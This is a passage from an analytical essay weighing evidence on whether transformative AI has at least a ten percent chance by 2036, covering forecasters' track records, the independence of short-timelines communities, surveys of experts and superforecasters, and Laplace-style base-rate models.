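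A method that assigns a low probability to transformative AI earns a little credit for each year that passes without it. The credit is small because, on almost any view, the great majority of years will pass that way. A method that gave 20 percent would also have predicted no transformative AI in nearly all of those years.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Sceptics often point out that people have been wrongly predicting human-level AI for decades. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive and found that the most common ones put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would be a serious reason to doubt the whole field.

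That second finding was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive* traces it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still repeats the finding while calling the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming".

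The early failed predictions are also less typical than they look. Before 1980, several people publicly predicted human-level AI by dates that have now passed. But a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, and its results suggest that most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction. People who volunteer a date in public may well be those who expect human-level AI soonest, so public statements can make a field look more optimistic than it was.

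Survey forecasts of human-level AI can hardly be tested yet. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys, beginning in 1972, and reports that all their combined forecasts for human-level AI fall after 2030. It also cites an estimate that about 1,300 public predictions, of varying quality, had been made by 2018. A large number of forecasts therefore does not guarantee a long track record.

Past failed predictions should count little against an estimate that transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within fifteen years. If the chance had been 10 percent in every fifteen-year period since the field began in 1956, the probability of reaching 2026 without transformative AI would be 61 percent. If it had been 50 percent, that probability would be only 4 percent, so the seventy-year wait is strong evidence against a forecaster who kept giving even odds.

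If a field has been too optimistic, its forecasts might still deserve a general discount, but it would be odd to discount Karnofsky's estimate because other people, using other methods, once confidently named a date. Those failures should make readers distrust narrow forecasts, including those that confidently rule out an early date.

### *AI 2027* and the forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants expected too little progress from AI, while the AI Futures Project, a well-known group with very short timelines, expected too much. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI companies could automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence, all within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's first months with reality.

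Progress on the numerical measures ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, although the group admits that some were easy. It correctly predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. It also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now puts the lead at two months or less.

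The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and got 65 percent by averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, but the group preferred to average by category because seven of its fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. It published every prediction and result, so critics can recalculate the average.

If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group puts this stretch between mid-2028 and mid-2030, still years before 2036.

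That is not strong support for the floor, because the first year did not test the part of the scenario that matters most, in which AI leads to superintelligence by speeding up AI research. On this measure, progress was behind the scenario. The group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of that year is now similar to its original one for the beginning. OpenAI's revenue was on schedule, but that gives readers who doubt that AI research will accelerate itself little reason to change their minds. The scenario also describes a single course of events without giving probabilities for each step, so nobody can work out its calibration.

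The 421 forecasters in the survey where Cotra came third also mostly had short timelines. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for five AI benchmarks at the end of 2025 were mostly good. They expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7 percent. They overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88 percent when it was 80.9, and underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62 percent when it was 82. Their forecasts outside the benchmarks were worse. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost twice their forecast of $16 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

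Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those with later dates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that benchmark forecasts may fail to separate the two sides because a person can have long timelines and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, if they doubt that the scores reveal much about replacing human workers. Ege Erdil, whose timelines are long, disagrees with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project about how much the scores reveal. If both expect the same scores, their records of predicting scores can't show which of them is right about 2036.

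### From months to decades

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research led to the term superforecaster, wrote in 2015 that there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years. Sempere, who quotes the 2015 passage, thinks short-range forecasters may learn habits that mislead them on long-range questions. For example, expecting things to change more slowly than people think works well over a few months but might work badly over decades.

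Some evidence points the other way. Sempere cites a 2023 study in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead, with a Brier score of 0.07. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who always said 8 percent about events that happen 8 percent of the time would score about the same. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a survey about the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years, in which superforecasters' ranges contained the answer more often than academics' ranges did. It calls such evidence scant. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic difficulty as slow feedback and a lack of good short-term stand-ins for the outcomes that matter.

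AI systems now provide an unusual test of how much a short-range forecasting record should count. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In Metaculus's results for spring 2026, based on 99 shared questions, they trailed by 1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots.

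The questions resolve within months. A typical one from the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. If a good record on such questions were enough to make a 2036 forecast credible, one from these bots should now get about as much weight as one from a top human forecaster.

There is good reason to ask how a forecasting bot reached its answer before accepting it. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for forecasting Tesla's deliveries next quarter. On a question about transformative AI, it would lower the probability the bot gives, and the bot's track record doesn't show whether it should. Human forecasters may have learned the same rule from practice, without writing it down where others can see it.

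A bot can also score well by copying other forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone. It adds that in an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. Copying a good market is a sensible way to predict next month's events, but a system that copied when forecasting 2036 would only repeat timeline forecasts that people have already published, so counting it as a separate method would count those forecasts twice.

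Superforecasters may also have been too cautious about AI's progress on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast was that AI would beat the human baseline by 2028, and experts and the public gave later dates. AI had roughly matched that baseline by the summer of 2026.

### Can a record show skill at low probabilities?

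Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no track record could show who is good at estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. One reason is that extinction is unlike anything forecasters have predicted before. Someone's success at predicting elections, for example, would not be a good reason to believe their prediction that aliens will land within a year. Another reason is that forecasting scores barely change when someone misjudges the probability of a very unlikely event.

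A track record can fail to show which of two forecasters is better. In one thought experiment, F and G forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so F is the better forecaster. Yet for a 95 percent chance that F gets the better score, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. G's forecasts differ from the true probabilities on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck on all the other events hides the difference.

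The ten percent claim concerns much larger probabilities. If G never goes below ε, the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. Raising ε from 1 to 10 percent greatly reduces that number, but it is still impractically large, largely because F and G are given different questions, most of which are unrelated to the disagreement. If both answer the same questions, and all the true probabilities lie below G's minimum, the number becomes manageable.

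| Questions and scoring rule | G never below 1% | G never below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities, Brier score | about 1 trillion | about 1 million |
| Different questions, all probabilities, logarithmic score | about 100 million | about 10,000 |
| Same questions, probabilities below G's minimum, logarithmic score | about 1,000 | about 100 |

A hundred questions is a realistic size for a tournament, so the argument about rare events is much weaker when applied to the ten percent claim. Enough suitable questions would eventually reveal a forecaster who is never willing to go below ten percent.

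The main difficulty is finding suitable questions, which would have to be about large changes caused by AI, be reasonably independent of one another, and resolve well before 2036. The 2022 tournament has so far produced 38 resolved questions across all subjects. The objection about aliens and elections therefore still applies, though to a lesser degree. Transformative AI is more like the things forecasters have predicted successfully than human extinction is, but it is still very different from a benchmark score.

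Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think forecasting AI milestones is more achievable, and that someone who has predicted past milestones well will probably do so again. But they worry that milestones precise enough to score often mean little. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number because the question only required AI to match people on graduate exams. They consider such exams a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers.

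They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. They argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the upper end of their range, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is far too low more than one that is too high. In a footnote, they say more precisely that the forecaster should report the mean. For someone who finds 1 percent and 19 percent equally plausible, the mean is 10 percent, which is the right probability whether or not the forecast is scored.

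Defenders of such forecasts reply that unusual events can be forecast. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened, while some commentators were still ruling it out. One success chosen afterwards proves little about forecasters in general. The defenders' stronger argument is that forecasters can be judged on what happens before the final outcome. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, others have reason to discount their view that AI is mostly hype. People who disagree about the distant outcome can also often name a nearer event on which they disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and a worried forecaster gives it 80 percent. If the attack happens, it favours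 the worried forecaster by 80 to 1.

Track records can help settle a disagreement only when the forecasters expect different things in the near future. Superforecasters and domain experts gave different forecasts on the 2022 AI questions, but Erdil and Lifland apparently expect similar benchmark results. Davidson's model makes no predictions about benchmarks or cyberattacks, so it cannot earn a good or bad track record before the outcome it forecasts is known.

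The track record so far can shift weight between methods, but not by much. For example, if high methods average 25 percent for 2036, low methods average 5 percent, and the two groups start with equal weight, the overall average is 15 percent. If past performance favoured the high methods by 2.5 to 1, as the tournament's AI questions do when treated as a single surprise, the average would rise to about 19 percent. If it favoured the low methods by the same ratio, the average would fall to about 11 percent, still above the floor. Neither result would justify giving the other group no weight, so track record alone cannot defend the universal claim against a method that gives 5 percent.

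## Independence from communities that expect short timelines

Many of the people who give a high probability of transformative AI by 2036 belong to the short-timelines community, the overlapping networks of AI safety researchers, AI laboratory staff, funders and forecasters who mostly expect it soon. They read one another's work, and some of them fund or employ one another. When ten of them agree, they may have reached that view independently, or they may all be relying on the same evidence.

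A forecaster can be independent of a community that expects short timelines by not belonging to it, by having no stake in the answer, or by making errors that its members don't share. Forecasters often have one kind of independence without the others. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has fallen out with the AI safety movement that helped create it, and is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Its ties to the movement have weakened while its financial stake in fast AI progress has grown. Ege Erdil worked as a researcher at Epoch AI, one of the main organisations in AI forecasting, yet he expects long timelines. A forecaster with no social ties to AI and no financial stake in it can still take a date from Metaculus and repeat any errors in it.

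Shared errors matter most because they determine how much an extra opinion adds. Outsiders can rarely observe these errors, so they look at community membership and funding instead.

### When a second expert adds nothing

An expert's opinion is evidence to the extent that the expert is likelier to hold it if it is true than if it is false. Let H be some claim, let X mean that one expert believes H, and let Y mean that another expert does. For the first expert alone, the strength of the evidence is

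P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

If both experts believe H, it is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The right-hand bracket measures what the second expert adds. If that person copies everything the first expert believes, both probabilities in the bracket are 1, and their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman then shows that the same is true of someone who follows the first expert only 80 or 40 percent of the time, provided the chance of following is the same whether H is true or false.

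Suppose a listener starts out undecided about whether present methods, given enough computing power, can produce transformative AI. Suppose also that the first expert has a 60 percent chance of believing this claim if it is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false.

| Second expert | Agrees if H is true | Agrees if H is false | Strength of evidence | Listener's confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
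| None | | | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Usually follows, true or false | 80% | 80% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Follows less often if H is false | 80% | 50% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| Conditionally independent | 60% | 30% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Two experts are conditionally independent if, once the truth about H is fixed, knowing one's opinion doesn't help you predict the other's. Goldman doesn't require that much. A second expert who is only partly independent still adds some evidence about H, as the fourth row shows.

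He describes two ways a second expert can be partly independent of the first. The second expert may reach H by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or the second expert may start from the first one's reasons, look for flaws the first never considered, and agree only after finding no fatal one. So a forecaster who has read Cotra's report can add evidence by checking its assumptions, but not by only remembering its median date.

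The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should presume experts are independent until they learn otherwise, which would let them simply count how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field very often take their views from a common third person or group, even when they don't influence each other directly. Presuming dependence seems safer for AI timelines, a small field with a few widely read reports. Rejecting a simple count also means that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other.

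### Counting a group's opinions

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a group's size is really worth. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with correlation r. Averaging their forecasts reduces the random error by as much as averaging this many fully independent forecasters would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. A hundred count as less than 1.25, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters count as about 3.6.

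An outsider is especially valuable when the community's forecasters tend to make the same errors. For example, ten forecasters in the community might have errors with a correlation of 0.8, while an equally accurate outsider has errors unrelated to theirs. A plain average gives the outsider 9 percent of the weight, but the weighting that minimises the error gives 45 percent. If the ten each give a 25 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and the outsider gives 5 percent, the plain average is 23 percent and the error-minimising average is 16 percent.

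Nobody can measure r for the date of transformative AI, because that would require many forecasts of similar events and the outcomes of all of them. Agreement alone doesn't measure r, since forecasters who are all correct also agree. The formula still shows how little is gained by adding a twentieth forecaster to a group that relies on the same few sources.

### Who wrote, reviewed and paid for the forecasts

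Open Philanthropy produced many of the reports behind Karnofsky's 2021 estimate while he was its co-chief executive. It wanted the reports to guide its grants, which gave it a reason to get the date right. But it was already spending money on AI risk, so it may also have been readier to accept an early date than a late one. Two of the three friends Karnofsky had relied on for his 2016 estimate, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic.

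Open Philanthropy tried to correct for this by commissioning outside reviews. Machine learning researchers reviewed biological anchors, economists reviewed a report on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability reviewed Davidson's model. Nobody reviewed the report on past AI hype, and nobody separately reviewed the extrapolation of long-run economic growth. These reviews are close to Goldman's second kind of independence, in which a critic starts with someone else's argument and tries to break it. They are good evidence that the reports contain no obvious blunder in economics or neuroscience, but weaker evidence for the date, because each group of reviewers saw only one part of the case and Open Philanthropy, which wanted the answer, chose them.

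The forecasts also depend on one another. Karnofsky drew on Cotra's model, and Epoch AI's set of five judgment-based forecasts included both Karnofsky's and Cotra's own. If the average correlation among the five was 0.5, which is only a guess, they were worth about 1.7 independent opinions. Even some sceptical forecasts use Cotra's model. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar put superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament into that model, and the chance that someone could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2050 fell from Cotra's 46 percent to about 20. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI would take, however, so any error in that estimate affects both results.

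METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete have become another common source. The AI Futures Model builds on them, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel to predict them. If the measurements exaggerate how well AI does on ordinary work, several forecasts will be too early for the same reason. The institute also helped METR (2025) with a pilot survey that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how AI might speed up its own development. Some forecasters use other people's changes of mind directly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* treats the history of others' updates as evidence about how to update next.

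Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as independent approaches, and argue that their joint movement towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This warning considerably weakens their argument. Survey respondents and Metaculus users all saw ChatGPT appear and could all read the models of computing power, so part of the joint movement was many people reacting to the same news. The agreement is still some evidence, because the same news could have left some methods' forecasts unchanged, but it is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

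Their review has ties of its own. Its acknowledgements include Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, but also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such forecasts. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which human researchers then checked and revised. The review nevertheless recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. It cites FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI developed, as an example of what can go wrong. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

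The Forecasting Research Institute organised both the 2022 tournament and the continuing expert panel, the two most useful outside checks on the community's dates. The institute's June 2026 update lists no funders, so readers need other sources to judge the panel's financial independence.

None of these ties shows that a forecast is wrong. Goldman's examples of biased experts include a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire and who must testify strongly to be hired again. He adds that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders so that it wins funding. AI companies and safety organisations raise money more easily if their investors or donors expect powerful AI soon. Sceptics have interests too. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and it disputes the claim that those superforecasters are "bullish" about AI's chances of beating them.

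### Who joins and who answers

A group can also lean one way because of who joins it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that colleagues then keep reinforcing this belief. They say something similar about forecasters, whose community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members worry about AI risk. People with such worries may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure the effect, and they are writing about estimates of human extinction, but their argument applies fairly well to timelines because both kinds of estimate share the premise that AI is powerful.

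Surveys add another selection effect, because researchers who find the topic interesting may be more likely to reply. Only 17 percent of the AI researchers invited to the 2022 survey responded. But non-response would have to be quite selective to push the average below the ten percent floor. If respondents gave an average probability of 20 percent for 2036, the average across everyone invited would still be ten percent as long as non-respondents would have averaged at least 8 percent.

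The best recent data on the gap between insiders' and outsiders' expectations of AI come from Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and American adults mostly the same questions. A Korean summary of their work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
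|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of their own job | over 50% | 5% of workers |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| US economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. If the whole world grew as fast as the staff's answers imply for America, it would pass one common threshold for transformative AI, 15 percent growth in a year.

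These numbers fit every explanation of the gap. People who expect a lot from AI may apply to Anthropic, staff gain financially if the company succeeds, and staff have more experience with the best models. Two details suggest that experience explains part of the gap. Staff and public largely agreed about what AI can do now, and in both groups people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment, to a similar degree. So the groups seem to reason alike about the economy but differ about how fast AI will improve. These results don't show an outsider which group's expectation is better, but they suggest that forecasts from fifty more Anthropic employees would add little to forecasts from the first fifty.

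### Karnofsky's concession

Karnofsky imagined a sceptic who finds the discussion of transformative AI too "small, homogeneous and insular", and too much like a story that clever people tell about their own place in history. He agreed with this description, but not with the sceptic's conclusion that the subject should be ignored until hundreds or thousands of experts had formed a mature field and reached a consensus.

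Karnofsky gave three reasons for taking his timeline estimate seriously without waiting for a field of experts to reach consensus. First, transformative AI might arrive before such a field exists. Second, taking the claim seriously is the best way to attract critics who could refute it. Third, people who always wait for consensus will never be early to notice anything important, so some risk of self-delusion is worth accepting. These are good reasons to act on an uncertain estimate, but they don't make it more likely to be right, so a reader could accept all three and still discount the estimate because it comes from an insular community.

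A more direct reply is that people may have joined the community because the evidence persuaded them. In that case, their agreement results from good arguments, and holding it against them would be perverse. Karnofsky reports that he believed the case more strongly after years of looking for a fatal flaw.

If members joined a community because they already found the case for short timelines persuasive, they may not be following the crowd, but their number is less informative. Suppose a thousand people study the case, which persuades 300 of them if it is sound and 100 if it is unsound. Those it persuades join the community, and the rest go back to their own work. Either way, an outsider sees a community that agrees almost unanimously. To judge the case from its effect on people, the outsider would need to know what share of those who studied it were persuaded, but nobody kept a record of those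 who left.

Panels that recruit people before showing them the arguments come closer to providing that record. Narayanan and Kapoor note that months of persuasion in the 2022 tournament changed few minds on its extinction questions. Results from the newer panel give the community's defenders more support. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members judged how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20, while the public's hardly moved. Superforecasters started lower and ended close to the experts. New evidence seems to have persuaded people outside the community, though they may instead have been moving towards forecasts they had read. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which is little time to work out a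 date from scratch.

### What people further outside expect

Surveys of AI researchers are the oldest evidence from outside the communities that expect short timelines, though members of those communities have often run them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported median estimates of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where concern about advanced AI was already common. The largest survey since then, in autumn 2023, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

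The table compares the main groups. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the probability rises in a straight line between the dates with figures.

| Group and sample | What they forecast | Their figures | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (2,778 in all) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 28% |
| Same survey | Every occupation becomes fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | just under 10% |
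| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (32–34) | One system passes four tests | 5% by 2035, 50% by 2060 | 7% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (23–24) | Same | 5% by 2029, 50% by 2046 | 24% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (27–32) | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 | 7% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (12–15) | Same | 3% by 2030, 45.5% by 2050 | 16% |
| Superforecasters after the tournament (78) | World output grows more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | under 4% |
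| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 | 16% |

The four tests in the tournament's question were a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning an Atari game within 100 hours of play. The experts in these rows include specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics. Only five of the experts who answered the question about Bostrom specialised in AI.

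The superforecasters of 2022 are therefore an outside group that gave a probability below ten percent on every wording of the question, and far below ten percent on the wording closest to a transformed economy. Their forecasts on the tournament's early AI questions also tended to be too low. But anyone making a universal claim still has to account for them, and can't dismiss them as members of the short-timelines community.

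By spring 2026 the superforecasters had changed their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is a much higher bar than an Atari game and a Turing test. Even so, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' 2050.

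Those medians leave out the one in five chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Including it moves the date by which the experts give AGI a 50 percent chance to around 2057. Their figures imply about a 16 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the yearly chance is constant from now to 2039, or about 12 percent if the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily. Multiplying medians from different questions is crude, and a steeper rise would put the estimate below 10 percent.

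Another question from the same survey is closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Experts gave an average 35 percent chance that AI's impact would be at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5 percent. Even if only a third of that probability fell before the end of 2036, both groups would be above the floor. These figures are averages, which a few very confident people can raise, whereas the AGI figures are medians. Even allowing for that difference, it is hard to see why AI would be more likely to rival agriculture's impact by 2040 than to match good office workers by 2039, unless respondents expect that impact well before AGI.

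### Disputes over the questions

Outsiders' disagreement with the community depends partly on what survey organisers ask them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date for a 10 percent chance from 2027 to 2037. The deadline in the ten percent claim falls between those dates.

The tournament's superforecasters gave inconsistent answers in the survey that followed it. They put the chance of economic growth above 15 percent at 3.8 percent by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100, although any such growth by 2070 would also count towards the 2100 forecast. About 26 percent of them gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet 38 percent agreed that it would arise within the next fifty years. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no reward for accuracy. These inconsistencies are too small to turn a 4 percent forecast into a 10 percent one, but they suggest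 that few respondents had a worked-out view of the date.

The expert panel's first report, in 2025, included a question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked respondents to predict how the panel would later divide over which scenario best matched reality. The options did not include "none of these". The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance. Critics objected that a scenario can match best without coming true, and that predicting how other people will vote is different from predicting what will happen. According to comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, it revised both the report and the post. The spring 2026 question about AGI again asks respondents to predict the panel's majority opinion, although it has a much clearer definition.

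Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers can also undermine the independence that makes an outside panel useful. The 2022 tournament did this for distant dates because nobody could check the real answers in time. This is meant to work because the truth is the obvious answer for everyone to converge on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once a tournament has published its medians, those become the obvious answer for participants in the next tournament.

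### Errors that outsiders share

Superforecasters may be independent of the AI safety community but not of one another. Most of them earned the title in the same geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and Good Judgment later added strong performers from its own public site. The 2022 tournament and the current panel both drew from this pool. If training and selection led them all to expect little change, averaging eighty of their forecasts will not remove that bias.

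Superforecasters' views also converged during the tournament. The spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 percent, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35 percent. On the question about Bostrom, the spread shrank by 42 percent for superforecasters and roughly tripled for the specialists, of whom there were only five. The superforecasters may have learned from one another's arguments, as the organisers wanted. Their convergence also means that their final forecasts contain fewer separate opinions than their number suggests. Some teams cited other people's forecasts as reasons for earlier or later dates, and at least one discounted Metaculus for being too optimistic about AI.

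Economists share a different source, the history of earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. An economist who expects AI to spread at that pace will not expect it to have transformed the economy by 2036, and neither will most colleagues who learned from the same cases. They may be right, but if advanced AI can speed up its own adoption, for instance by adapting itself to each firm, they will all make the same mistake. A study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and co-authors at the Chicago Federal Reserve and three universities tracks the forecasts of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Comparing these groups can show whether opinions differ by profession, but not which profession is relying on the right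 history.

Since members of a group tend to share errors, one cautious approach is to count each group as a single opinion. Suppose the short-timelines community gives 25 percent for 2036, the superforecasters of 2022 give 7 percent, and AI researchers give just under 10 percent when asked about occupations, the less favourable wording. The average is about 14 percent. Without the community, it falls to between 8 and 9 percent, which is below the floor. Replacing the 2022 superforecasters with the expert panel of 2026 raises the average of the two outside groups to between 11 and 13 percent, and using the researchers' answer about tasks instead of occupations raises it to about 20 percent or higher. The average can therefore stay above the floor without the community, but only with recent forecasts or the more favourable wording.

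## Explicit and checkable assumptions

Most timeline forecasts have little track record, and nobody can measure how independent they are of one another. Their assumptions are easier to examine, provided the forecaster has written them down. A method can meet this criterion at three levels:

- The forecaster states every assumption, so that anyone can change one and recalculate the answer.
- The assumptions concern things people can measure, such as how fast AI research is growing or what it costs to train a model.
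- Someone has since measured them and compared the results with what the forecaster assumed.

A forecaster who says "20 percent" and gives reasons but no calculation does not reach the first level, though the reasons may be good.

Even the first level helps locate a disagreement. In its 2023 review, Epoch AI could not tell why judgment-based forecasts gave earlier dates than explicit models. The forecasters might have distrusted the models, or accepted them with different inputs. If they had written down their inputs, Epoch's staff could have compared the numbers.

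Three forecasts with fully explicit arithmetic still reach very different answers. Davidson gives AGI an 8 percent chance by the end of 2036. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, using a demanding definition, give it less than 1 percent by 2043. The model behind *AI 2027* predicted that AI would outperform the best programmers within a few years.

### Seventy years of failed attempts

Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. He assumes that every year of AI research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that at the outset every value of that chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(n + 2). AI research went 64 years without producing AGI between 1956 and 2020, so the chance was 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 percent for the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

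That is twice the ten percent floor, but the rule absurdly implies that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance of arriving in the first ten. Davidson keeps the rule but replaces the 50 percent with a first-year chance, f, that better fits how long ambitious research takes.

Choosing a low f is like pretending that researchers had already made 1/f attempts before 1956, of which one succeeded and b failed, where

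b = 1/f − 1

After n real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). The chance that all of the next m years fail is the product of m such fractions:

(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (b + n + m)

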